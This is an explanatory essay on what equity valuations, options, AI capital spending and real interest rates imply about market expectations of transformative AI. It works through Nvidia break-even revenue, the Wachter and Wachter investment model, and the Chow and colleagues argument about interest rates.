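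Of all these episodes, the reaction to the proposed slowdown comes closest to a judgement about the pace of AI. But investors could have reacted this way without expecting AI to become transformative, because a slowdown would in any case reduce orders for chips and give software companies more time before AI replaced their products. The fall in chip shares was also short-lived. The Business Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and Treasury yields retreat* reports that chip shares jumped 4.3% on 21 September, when investors saw signs that AI spending was still growing, and oil prices and bond yields fell.

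### Relative prices and the missing date

Comparing two companies' share prices helps because many influences affect both. Suppose both shares are like the $100 one in the first section, whose payments grow at 3%. If the discount rate rises from 8% to 9%, both fall to $83, and the gap between them stays at zero. If only one falls, investors have probably learned something about that company or its industry. The level of the whole market can't be compared in this way. It also combines the gains of companies that benefit from AI with the losses of those it harms, which is how software shares could fall so far in early 2026 while the S&P 500 stayed flat.

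The comparison works less well if the companies are not equally sensitive to interest rates. Suppose one company's payments grow at 5% instead of 3%. Its shares start at $167 and fall to $125 when the discount rate rises to 9%. That is a loss of 25%, compared with 17% for the other company, even though there was no news about AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar companies, or by adjusting for how each share usually responds to the market and to interest rates.

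Relative prices also reveal little about some of the beliefs that matter most for AI timelines. Suppose a chipmaker will pay its shareholders $20 in ten years and a software company will pay $10. If investors come to see a 30% chance that humanity will be extinct by then, both payments lose 30% of their value, and the first is still worth twice as much as the second. The ratio also stays the same if they come to expect such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi show that this holds for any two payments due at the same time, because their relative price depends only on futures in which money still has value. Real companies pay out over many years, so a higher chance of extinction would reduce the value of those with distant profits more. But a rise in interest rates would do the same, so an observer could easily confuse the two.

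Even a very large relative movement doesn't give a date. Suppose a software company's shares are worth $100, on the same assumptions as before, and then fall by a third, about as far as software shares had fallen by February 2026. Investors might now expect every future payment to be a third smaller. They might instead be certain that AI will end the payments in about 23 years, or see a 50% chance that it will end them in eight and a half years. Each of these beliefs gives a price of about $67. Even if an observer knew which belief was right, any date it gave would be for AI replacing one company's products, which could happen long before AI transforms the economy, or without AI ever doing so.

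## What high AI valuations and investment imply

Event studies don't show what investors expected beforehand, but the level of a share price partly does. If a company is worth far more than its current profits could justify, investors probably expect profits to grow, and an observer can estimate by how much.

### From a market value to a revenue

*Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, a set of slides from late 2025 by Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, calculates the sales Nvidia would need to justify a market value of $5 trillion. It works backward from the share-price formula P = D/(r − g). Damodaran uses a discount rate (r) of 9% and long-run growth (g) of 4%, so shareholders would need to receive 5% of the market value, or $250 billion, next year. Nvidia would also have to reinvest about 6% of its profit to keep growing, so it would need a profit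 of $267 billion. It was keeping 53 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, so it would need sales of $503 billion next year, or $483 billion this year.

Nvidia's revenue was then $57 billion a quarter, or $228 billion a year, which is less than half the required revenue. Shareholders want a return of 9% a year and receive perhaps 2% in cash, so the company's value has to grow by 7% a year while they wait. If Nvidia takes five years to get there, that growth raises the required revenue to $678 billion a year.

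The answer changes a lot with the inputs. If competition cut Nvidia's profit to 30 cents per dollar of sales, the $483 billion would become about $850 billion. The Information reports that UBS HOLT, a well-regarded valuation model, valued Nvidia at $22 trillion when its market value was $4.46 trillion. In the simple formula, lowering r − g from 5% to 1% multiplies the price by five.

Nvidia went on to earn more than past calculations of this kind required. After its shares jumped in February 2024, Fortune (2024) calculated that the company would need yearly profits of $200 billion by 2034 to justify its share price. Nvidia earned $125 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to its results.

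On 3 December 2026, Nvidia was worth $3.64 trillion. By the same method and on Damodaran's assumptions, that value required revenue of about $352 billion a year, but Nvidia's latest quarter already amounted to $463 billion a year. The price was only about 14 times annualized profit. Investors seem to have expected sales or profit margins to fall, or to have wanted a return well above 9% for the risk.

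### Todd's estimate from Nvidia's share price

*The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (Todd, May 2024) extends the calculation from chips to the software that runs on them. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, first asked how much Nvidia's earnings had to grow relative to those of other companies. Comparing Nvidia with other companies roughly cancels out the market-wide discount rate, provided that Nvidia is about as risky as the average company. The table shows the remaining steps.

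| Step | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales that justify Nvidia's price | Current profit margins, then average growth | Over $180 billion, or about $200 billion by 2027 |
| Cost of chips in working data centres | Other hardware and electricity add 80% | $360 billion |
| Software revenue needed to avoid losses | Staff add at least 40% | $500 billion |
| Software revenue at normal profits | Developers earn an ordinary profit margin | $800 billion |
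| What customers would be willing to pay | Many value the software at more than its price | Up to several trillion dollars |

Todd dated these amounts by assuming that chip spending would grow by 35% a year. Because chips last only a few years, software revenue would have to reach the required level before 2028. Todd thought that level was a big increase from 2024, but low for anyone who believed that AI could start to automate a large fraction of jobs before 2030. On this reading, investors expected a very large new industry but not transformative AI within a few years.

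Chip sales are already running at more than twice Todd's figure for 2027. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, an annual rate of $430 billion. It is much less clear that software revenue has kept up.

Buyers can earn back the cost of a chip over its working life. As Todd explained to a commenter, $100 billion of chips that last four years need to bring in at least $25 billion a year, before other costs. If chip purchases double every year and have now reached $430 billion, the cost of the last four years' chips, spread over four years, is about $200 billion a year. With Todd's allowances for hardware, electricity and staff, software companies would need revenue of about $510 billion a year to break even. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year. The comparison is incomplete, because Google and Meta also use AI chips to improve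 search and advertising, and that income doesn't count as AI software sales. But chip buyers may well be spending far ahead of their revenue.

Todd's critics in the comments mostly accepted that the scenario was plausible but objected to the claim that the share price implied it. Grayden wrote that nobody can derive revenue, or the shape of its growth, from a share price, and that Todd could say only that the forecast was consistent with the price. Wayne Chang pointed out that the same price could reflect sales of $180 billion by 2027, or slower growth to that level by 2030 or 2035 if investors used a lower discount rate.

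The same price can be consistent with sales arriving at very different dates. Under Damodaran's allowance for waiting, a price justified by sales of $180 billion in 2024 is equally consistent with sales of $221 billion in 2027, $270 billion in 2030 or $379 billion in 2035.

Todd replied that the yearly path was a further extrapolation, chosen to match Nvidia's recent growth and roughly in line with analysts' forecasts, and that the broad conclusion held under plausible changes to the assumptions. That defence works for the size of the industry, since a lower profit margin, for example, would mean that Nvidia had to sell even more chips. It is less convincing for the dates, which came from the assumed growth rate and the lifespan of the chips. Nvidia's later success can't settle the question either, because a share price reflects an average over good and bad outcomes, and investors in 2024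 may have seen the actual outcome as one of the better ones.

### Adding up the whole industry

An estimate can look reasonable for one company but not for all its rivals and suppliers as well. Goldman Sachs therefore compared the value of the whole industry with what AI might earn for the economy. Its baseline was the $8 trillion estimate already mentioned, from an October 2025 note by Joseph Briggs and colleagues, which argued that AI investment was sustainable (Fortune, 2025). A month later, their colleagues Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang compared that figure with share prices. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that companies connected with AI had gained more than $19 trillion in value since ChatGPT's release, which matched the top of Goldman's plausible range. Chip companies and private AI developers, whose gains are the easiest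 to attribute to AI, had together gained more than $8 trillion.

Wilson and Chang warned that investors might be committing the "fallacy of aggregation", which is to value every company as if it will be one of the winners. Suppose five developers are competing for a market that will support one winner, worth $2 trillion. If each has a 20% chance, each is worth $400 billion, and together they are worth $2 trillion. But if each company's shareholders believe it has a 50% chance, they will value it at $1 trillion, and the five together will be valued at $5 trillion, even though the winner will be worth only $2 trillion. Damodaran calls this the "big market delusion". In November 2025, by Damodaran's count, investors valued the ownership of large language models at $1.5 trillion or more, while revenue from them was below $100 billion.

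The "fallacy of extrapolation" is to treat a temporary burst of profit as permanent, although competition usually erodes it. This was the bigger worry by the following summer. Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026) puts the gain in market value at $27 trillion by July, against a baseline that had risen only to $9 trillion. Prices had not risen relative to expected earnings that year, because the earnings forecasts had risen too. But the investment boom was producing many of the profits, especially at companies that supply data centres, and those profits could shrink when the spending slows. Wilson and Chang called this the risk of an "earnings bubble". A low ratio of price to profit, like Nvidia's in December, therefore does not prove that the shares are cheap.

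The Bank of England was still worried about share valuations after prices fell in the autumn. Its November 2026 Financial Stability Report found them "stretched" and very dependent on AI companies delivering the expected profits (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). An earlier Reuters version of the story adds "on some measures" and reports that major share indices had fallen by around 4% to 6% in three months. The Bank also described the financing of AI as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque".

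Circular financing matters for reverse valuation as well as for financial stability. Nvidia invested in Anthropic in November 2025, and AI developers are among the main users of Nvidia's chips. If a supplier's investment helps pay for its own sales, those sales are weaker evidence that customers further down the supply chain want the product.

Even if investors are right to value AI companies at three times Goldman's baseline, they may not expect much faster technical progress. Some of the $27 trillion belongs to businesses that have little to do with AI, such as the big technology companies' older products. Wilson and Chang found it most credible to explain large gains by assuming that AI companies will capture an unusually large share of the profits. Only the part of the valuation that reflects larger or earlier productivity gains provides much evidence about AI timelines.

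### What planned investment implies

Companies' spending can also indicate what they expect, since a firm that builds a data centre presumably expects to earn its money back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate how much more productive AI would have to become for the investment to break even.

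| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Wachter and Wachter assume that the five companies were only replacing worn-out equipment in 2022. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, spending of $155 billion implies a stock of $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion. They then suppose that AI's productivity jumped once, just before 2024, by an unknown factor x. In their model, the best amount of equipment to own rises by the same factor.

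To reach the new level in the first year, the companies have to spend 620 × (x − 0.75), because three-quarters of the old stock is still usable. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so

620 × (1.75x − 0.75) = 2,452

which gives x ≈ 2.7. If the jump in productivity were smaller, the investment would lose money. The discount rate drops out of the calculation as long as it did not change, which is useful because estimates of the right rate for AI investment range from 10% to 25%.

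The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector, which began at about 3% of the economy. On its own, the jump would add 5.4% to GDP by 2030. That is far more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which Wachter and Wachter cite, that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years.

When the paper appeared in June 2026, about three-quarters of the $2,452 billion was still unspent or only partly spent. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter built that year's figure from contracts, leases and other disclosures. If the calculation stops at the end of 2026, the factor falls from 2.7 to about 2.0. The factor also varies widely by company. It is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, whose spending started from a very low level.

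Spending shows what managers believe, but Wachter and Wachter accept that managers could be wrong, as they were at the telecommunications companies that laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Competition can also lead to overinvestment even when every manager is realistic about the technology. If the winner takes most of the market, each company may build enough capacity to win it, and the total will exceed what the market needs. But cautious managers, or companies that restrict supply to keep prices high, may invest less than the technology justifies.

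The paper's more dramatic forecasts depend on further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of such a jump in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Further jumps | Their name for the scenario | Probability | AI's share of output | Added to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | 25% | 8% | 5.4% |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 19% | 19.7% |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 39% | 58.2% |

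Wachter and Wachter infer the size of these jumps from investment data, but they assume the probability. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, citing the wide spread of published AI timelines. The table therefore isn't independent evidence for any timeline. The scenario names also overstate the growth involved. Even in the "singularity" scenario, AI adds an average of 8.3% a year to growth, well short of the 30% a year that Chow and his co-authors use to define transformative AI.

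Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate the yearly chance of another jump in productivity after 2030. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 paid dividends of 1.06% of their market value. The formula D/P = r − g says that this dividend yield equals the discount rate minus the growth rate of dividends. With a discount rate of about 8%, it implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year after inflation. A jump raises productivity by 169%, so a 4% chance of one each year would produce this growth on average.

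This step is less reliable than the first. Companies also return money to shareholders through share buybacks, which made up most of the $28.1 billion Nvidia returned in its latest quarter. If buybacks brought total payments to 2.5% of market value, for example, the implied growth of those payments would be 5.5% and the yearly chance of a jump about 3.3%. The calculation also holds the discount rate fixed while expected growth rises to 7%, which the Ramsey rule suggests is unlikely.

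### Why faster growth can lower share prices

The share-price formula and the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, can be combined if a company's payments grow at the same rate as the economy and investors ignore risk. Subtracting g from both sides of the Ramsey rule gives

r − g = ρ + (σ − 1)g

and the ratio of price to next year's payment is

P/D = 1/(ρ + (σ − 1)g)

Faster growth raises both the payments and the discount rate. When σ is above 1, the discount rate effect is stronger, so the ratio falls. The ratio rises when σ is below 1 and doesn't change when σ is exactly 1. The table uses an impatience rate ρ of 4%.

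| Smoothing parameter σ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 5% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | no finite price |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 17 | 11 | 3 |

If σ is 2, the price of an average company would fall by more than 80% when investors came to expect growth of 30% instead of 2%. If σ is 0.5, the same change in expectations would raise the price without limit. The ratio of price to profit alone is therefore not enough to tell whether investors expect fast or slow growth.

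The 2023 appendix by Chow and colleagues reverses this condition, stating that higher growth lowers share prices if the intertemporal elasticity of substitution is greater than one. But the elasticity is 1/σ, so prices fall when it is less than one. If σ is 2, the elasticity is 0.5, and the ratio in the table falls as growth rises. The mistake doesn't affect their main argument, which requires only that the effect could go either way. However, a reader who believed that the elasticity was 0.5 and relied on the printed condition would wrongly conclude that expecting transformative AI should raise share prices.

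Wachter and Wachter assume an elasticity of exactly 1 when they turn from investment to interest rates and share prices. Higher expected growth then raises the return that investors demand by just enough to cancel its effect on the price, so the ratio of price to payment for a claim on the whole economy's consumption is 49.5 in every scenario, with or without AI. Earlier in the paper, they use the stock market's valuation to estimate the chance of future AI booms. This works only because that part of the model takes the required return as given, set by investors around the world. If the later model is right, the valuation of the whole market contains no information about those booms.

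A single chipmaker's valuation still could, because its payments can grow faster than the economy.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might also pay a high price for AI shares because they fear AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a household that could lose much of its income to AI and buys AI shares as partial insurance. (Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's specification, and Chen's preface describes the process.)

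In the main example, a "singularity" raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% of a larger total. Each dollar of AI dividends therefore becomes $3.20, while each dollar of other companies' dividends becomes $1.20.

Each extra dollar is also worth more to the poorer household. The model sets risk aversion at 4, which makes a dollar after the singularity worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as before. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening next year, the expected payment from an AI share in that event is 0.01 × 3.2, or about 3% of a current dividend. Multiplying by the higher value of a dollar, also 3.2, raises the event's contribution to the share's value to about 10% of a current dividend. Such differences add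 up over many years, and Chen reports that a 1% yearly probability roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares relative to other shares.

Listed AI shares give households only partial insurance because founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable AI equity, and some of the winning companies may not exist yet. If households could buy a share of everything that stands to gain from AI, they could insure themselves fully, and most of the extra value of listed AI shares would disappear. A higher risk of extinction also narrows the valuation gap between AI shares and other shares, because investors would not be alive to benefit from the insurance.

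Someone who assumed that investors cared only about expected profits would infer from the high price in this model a much higher probability of a singularity than investors actually believed. In the first section's example of a boom that made everyone four times richer, the market-implied probability was instead too low. Which error applies to AI depends on whether investors in the shares expect to gain or lose from AI.

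Chen shows that the insurance motive could produce valuation gaps of about the size seen in the market, but optimism about AI profits could too. Evidence about who buys the shares would better distinguish the two explanations. If fear of losing work is an important reason for buying AI shares, people in jobs exposed to AI should hold more of them than similar people in safer jobs.

### Booms and busts without irrationality

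Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have shown that a technology's share prices can soar and then crash even when investors make no mistakes. Part of their argument is that uncertainty about growth raises share prices. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and the discount rate is 10%. If investors know that payments will grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $100. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth either $62.50 or $250, which averages about $156. Investors pay more for the uncertain company because fast growth adds more to the price than slow growth takes away.

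In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi applied this idea to the dot-com boom. They found that the uncertainty needed to justify the Nasdaq's peak valuation in March 2000 was high but plausible. The same uncertainty could explain why internet shares were so volatile, since news kept changing people's estimates of long-run growth. By October 2002 the index had lost more than three-quarters of its value. In the example, the share falls from $156 to $100 if investors learn that growth will be 5%, the average they expected.

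Their later paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), explains why a crash can follow success. When few companies use a new technology, its failure would hardly affect most people, and investors can spread the risk by owning many other shares. As the technology succeeds and spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on it. A setback would then hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return to hold the shares. If the fast-growing company in the example had reached $250 and its discount rate then rose from 10% to 12%, its price would halve to $125, even with the technology doing as well as anyone had hoped. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005.

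They also argue that such booms are visible only in hindsight. Most new technologies are never adopted across the economy, and a historian who studies only those that were will find that prices rose and then fell. Investors at the time could not have known which technologies would succeed, so they had no easy way to profit from the pattern.

Some dot-com prices are hard to explain this way. In March 2000 the electronics company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public. As Lamont and Thaler showed in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Palm's share price then implied that 3Com's remaining stake was worth more than all of 3Com. Uncertainty about Palm's future can't explain the gap, because anyone who owned 3Com also owned a large piece of Palm. Irrational buying and rational uncertainty probably both contributed to the boom.

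AI stocks could crash without investors losing faith in AI. Prices could fall because investors became more certain how large AI's profits would be, even if those profits turned out to be about what they had expected, or because AI became so important that they could no longer avoid its risks.

### What options add

A share price averages over many outcomes, so a safe company and a long shot can have the same price. Suppose one company will certainly be worth $100 a share next year, and another has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 a share and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest and risk, both shares cost $100 today. But the two companies' call options, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a certain date, can have different prices. An option to buy at $200 is worth nothing for the first company and $80 for the second.

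In 2024, when Nvidia's shares cost about $124, the right to buy one for $275 by December 2026 cost $15, and the right to buy one for $280 cost $14.50. A trader who bought the first option and sold the second would pay 50 cents and receive $5 if the share ended above $280. The market-implied probability of that outcome was therefore 0.50/5, or about 10%.

The price of the $280 option also limits the market-implied probability of a tenfold rise in the share price, to $1,240, to at most about 1.5%. The share price alone can't give this limit. The option would pay $960 after such a rise but cost only $14.50, so the probability could not have been more than 14.50/960.

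But the options don't show why the share might rise. If Nvidia's price simply moved at random by about 3% a day, it would have had roughly a 9% chance of passing $280 by December 2026. The 10% therefore required no special belief about AI. (On 3 December 2026, two weeks before the options expired, Nvidia's shares were worth about $150.)

Options are also less informative about very large price rises, which interest AI forecasters most. The highest fixed price available on the 2026 options was $280, so nobody could compare the cost of options at $1,000 and $1,500 to see how traders divided the probability of prices above $280. Feldman and colleagues noted that trading is thin at the edge of the range. The market-implied probability of a boom is too low if traders expect the boom to make them richer.

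Expiry dates are an even tighter limit, because the longest options on individual shares usually last two to three years. An investor in 2024 who was certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2035 could not have bought a listed Nvidia option that lasted even until 2030.

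## What real interest rates say about AI timelines

Options on individual shares expire within about three years, but the US government sells inflation-protected bonds that last thirty years. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 can bet on it in the bond market, and enough such bets would move yields. In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues argued that if investors took short AI timelines seriously, long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they were.

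One clear advantage of interest rates over share prices is that good and bad outcomes push rates in the same direction. Under the Ramsey rule, people save less if they expect to be much richer or if they expect extinction, and lower saving raises rates. Expected profits raise share prices while the risk of extinction lowers them, so the two effects can cancel out.

Long-term real rates were low when the post appeared. The US thirty-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year and dipping below zero in March. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% a year, so its buyers agreed to get back about 30% of the purchasing power they had lent. Pension funds have a particular reason to buy such bonds, because they owe inflation-linked pensions, but the purchase is still odd for anyone who expects either abundance or extinction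 before 2071.

### The 2023 model

Chow and colleagues calculated how high rates should have been using a model in which the economy grows by 1.8% a year before transformative AI. The chance of transformative AI arriving is 2% a year until 2030, then 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052, a smoothed version of Cotra's 2022 forecast. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out, the median estimate of a grant-maker called the FTX Future Fund. If humanity survives, growth jumps to 30% a year. The smoothing parameter σ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year.

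| Probability of transformative AI | Thirty-year real rate in the model | Rise due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | – |
| 10% by 2043 | 3.3% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 3.9% | 1.1 points |
| Cotra's forecast, about 45% by 2043 | 5.9% | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 9.3% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 15.8% | 13.0 points |

The effect is only three percentage points, even though 30% growth implies an interest rate of 31% under the Ramsey rule, because the price of a thirty-year bond depends almost entirely on the futures in which transformative AI has not arrived. Twenty years of 30% growth would make people 190 times richer, so with σ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth 1/190 as much to them, and it would be worth nothing if humanity were extinct.

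Cotra's yearly probabilities imply a 37% chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2052. A lender who cares only about futures without it needs 1/0.37, or 2.7 times, as much money back after thirty years, which takes about 3.5 extra points of interest a year. This brings the model's thirty-year rate to 6.3% if AI is certain to kill everyone. The rate is 5.8% if AI is certain to be aligned, because people will not yet have had time to become very rich if it arrives late. Alignment therefore barely affects the thirty-year rate, which depends heavily on whether AI arrives.

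Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years and did not expect AI even as soon as Cotra did. As a check, they added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053. Cotra's timelines would then raise the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of about three.

The model's weak point is its starting level, a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, when the actual rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues describe this as a known fault of such simple models, which leave out precautionary saving among other things. They rely instead on the three-point difference between the model's rates with and without the prospect of transformative AI. But nobody can observe that difference, because investors see only one yield and have to guess what it would have been if nobody expected transformative AI.

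### Evidence that rates follow growth

The argument also depends on interest rates rising with expected growth in practice. Earlier research found only a modest link, and sometimes a negative one. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to how researchers measured real rates. Most took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted an inflation forecast extrapolated from past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have given a forecast of 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low.

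Earlier studies also often used short-term rates, and over a year or two higher rates can go with slower growth, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises rates.

Inflation-linked bonds avoid the first problem, since their yields are already real. Chow and colleagues compared these yields with economic growth over the next ten, fifteen or twenty years in the United States and Britain, and over the next ten years in Australia and Canada. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Taken literally, the American yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, though Chow and colleagues warn that this interpretation takes the data "far too seriously".

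That pattern is based on little data. The American series begins in 1999, the British in 1985, the Canadian in 1991 and the Australian in 1995, so by 2022 the four countries together had only ten complete, non-overlapping decades of data. Those decades were not independent, because the four economies tend to boom and slump together. Real rates and growth also both fell over much of the period, and an ageing population could have lowered both.

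The 2023 paper added a much larger data set of professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The link was statistically significant in nearly every version of the analysis, but changes in expected growth accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in the changes in real rates.

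Applying these data to transformative AI also requires extrapolating a long way. When Chow and colleagues compared one survey with the next, they dropped cases where the growth forecast had moved by more than half a percentage point, to exclude errors. A jump from 2% growth to 30% is 56 times that cutoff. If the relationship between expected growth and real rates held over that range, rates would rise by about 15 percentage points, but nobody can check whether it would hold. Chow and colleagues also promised a test of cause and effect, using news about patents as a source of changes in expected growth, but that work was still in progress.

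The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Nobody has a record of how interest rates respond to the prospect of it, so Chow and colleagues point to how individuals respond to the prospect of their own deaths. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who are pessimistic about their own survival save less, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people save less if they expect to die sooner. However, an individual's death differs from extinction because someone who expects others to survive them may still save for their children, and lenders who will outlive them still set the interest rate.

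Cold War surveys come closer to the case of a shared catastrophe. The post says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less, but the paper, which makes the same argument, says they saved more. The paper's wording looks like a slip, since it cites the finding as support for a theory that predicts less saving.

Chow and colleagues released another version of their paper in June 2026, titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise it, the central argument is unchanged, and the evidence is that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. An appendix covers several kinds of model in which faster growth would leave rates flat or lower them. These include models with new goods, which had a short section in the main text of the 2023 version.

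### The rise in yields since 2021

Real yields have risen substantially since Chow and colleagues first made their case. *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck.de, puts the ten-year real yield at 2.78% and the thirty-year at 3.19% on 23 November 2026. The ten-year yield had risen about one percentage point in a year. At an auction on 19 November, the Treasury had to offer 2.903% on ten-year inflation-protected bonds, the most since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

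The thirty-year yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021, according to *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter 2026). It has since risen by 3.8 percentage points, more than the whole effect of Cotra's timelines in the 2023 model. Yields might have moved in much this way if investors had been ignoring transformative AI in 2021 and came to share Cotra's view by 2026.

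Few people interpret the rise that way. Richter attributes the low starting point to the Federal Reserve, which bought a large part of the small market for inflation-protected bonds during the pandemic. Yields rose sharply once the Fed began to stop buying. Chow and colleagues thought that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy explained the two-point rise during 2022 better than a change in AI timelines. This explanation is sensible, but it weakens their argument. If monetary policy can raise thirty-year yields by two points in a year, it can also hold them down by two points, which makes a low yield weaker evidence about what investors expect from AI.

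Monetary policy probably had an important effect on real yields again in late 2026. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.66% to 2.91% in four trading sessions in November, and another aktiencheck.de article, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes the rise to investors who expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates further. In the 2023 model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the thirty-year yield by only twice as much as this four-session rise.

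Government debt could also explain the rise in yields, because the more the government borrows, the higher the yield it may have to offer to find enough lenders. *US-Anleihen* (19 November 2026) notes that yields alone can't show how much of the increase comes from expected rate rises and how much from a premium for debt and uncertainty.

AI could also have raised yields without anyone expecting it to be transformative. Companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises interest rates even if AI turns out to be about as important as the internet. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr has argued that AI will raise rates in this way, and also because households that expect higher wages will save less. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, has argued instead that AI will lower costs so much that interest rates can stay lower without causing inflation.

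Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tried to separate these causes. They used four models to remove the extra return that investors want for locking up their money, which leaves the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. This expected rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. They then added up the changes within a day of important news. The rate rose by 0.23 points around 52 pieces of news about government budgets, about a fifth of the total rise. It fell by 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings, and also fell around releases of AI models.

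Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest of the rise a puzzle and suggest it may have global causes, such as trade barriers and geopolitical tension that make foreign savers less willing to buy Western bonds. News might also reach prices too gradually for their method to detect. A company that announces bigger data-centre budgets every quarter changes the demand for savings, but the study's list of AI events includes none of those announcements. The data also stop in September 2025, before much of the latest rise.

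Today's yields are not high enough to need an unusual explanation. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, when presumably hardly any investors were thinking about transformative AI. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

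### Precautionary saving

One possible answer is that investors expect AI to transform the economy but aren't sure they will gain from it. An extra dollar is worth most to people who have become poor, so a small chance of hardship can affect the interest rate more than a large chance of riches.

Suppose people expect a 90% chance that AI will make them ten times richer in thirty years and a 10% chance that they will lose 80% of their income. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much as now in the good case and five times as much in the bad one. Weighted by probability, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59. Ignoring impatience, this gives a thirty-year interest rate of 1.8% a year, almost the same as the Ramsey rule gives for ordinary growth of 1.8%, so an observer who looked only at the bond yield could not tell that people expected AI to change their incomes this much.

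With σ at 2, the dollar is worth a hundredth as much in the good case and 25 times as much in the bad one. The average is 2.5, which gives an interest rate of −3.1%, compared with 3.6% under ordinary growth.

Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty can have this effect, and their stagnation test partly addresses the objection. But the worst outcome in that test, short of extinction, is that people stop getting richer, whereas many people fear that AI will make them poorer. That fear may matter especially for bonds, because a safe bond is one of the few assets that would still pay out if someone lost their job and their shares crashed.

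PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* makes an investor's case that AI could lower real rates in the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth, because people would save more as a precaution and faster growth would improve the government's expected finances.

### New goods and the value of future money

The 2023 model also assumes that extra money is worth less to people as they get richer. This is reasonable if growth only brings more of the same goods, but new goods might give people more reason to save. A medieval king would hardly have been better off with ten times as much grain and ten times as many candles, so he had little reason to save for them. If he had known that he would one day be able to buy antibiotics, he might have saved a great deal.

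Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to Chow and colleagues' argument because economic growth "is not really one thing". The economist Philip Trammell has shown that a steady supply of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. Suppose people will be ten times richer in 2045, but AI will have invented expensive treatments that add decades of healthy life. An extra dollar could be worth as much to them then as it is now. They would then have no reason to save less, and impatience would be the only term left in the Ramsey rule, giving a real rate of 1%.

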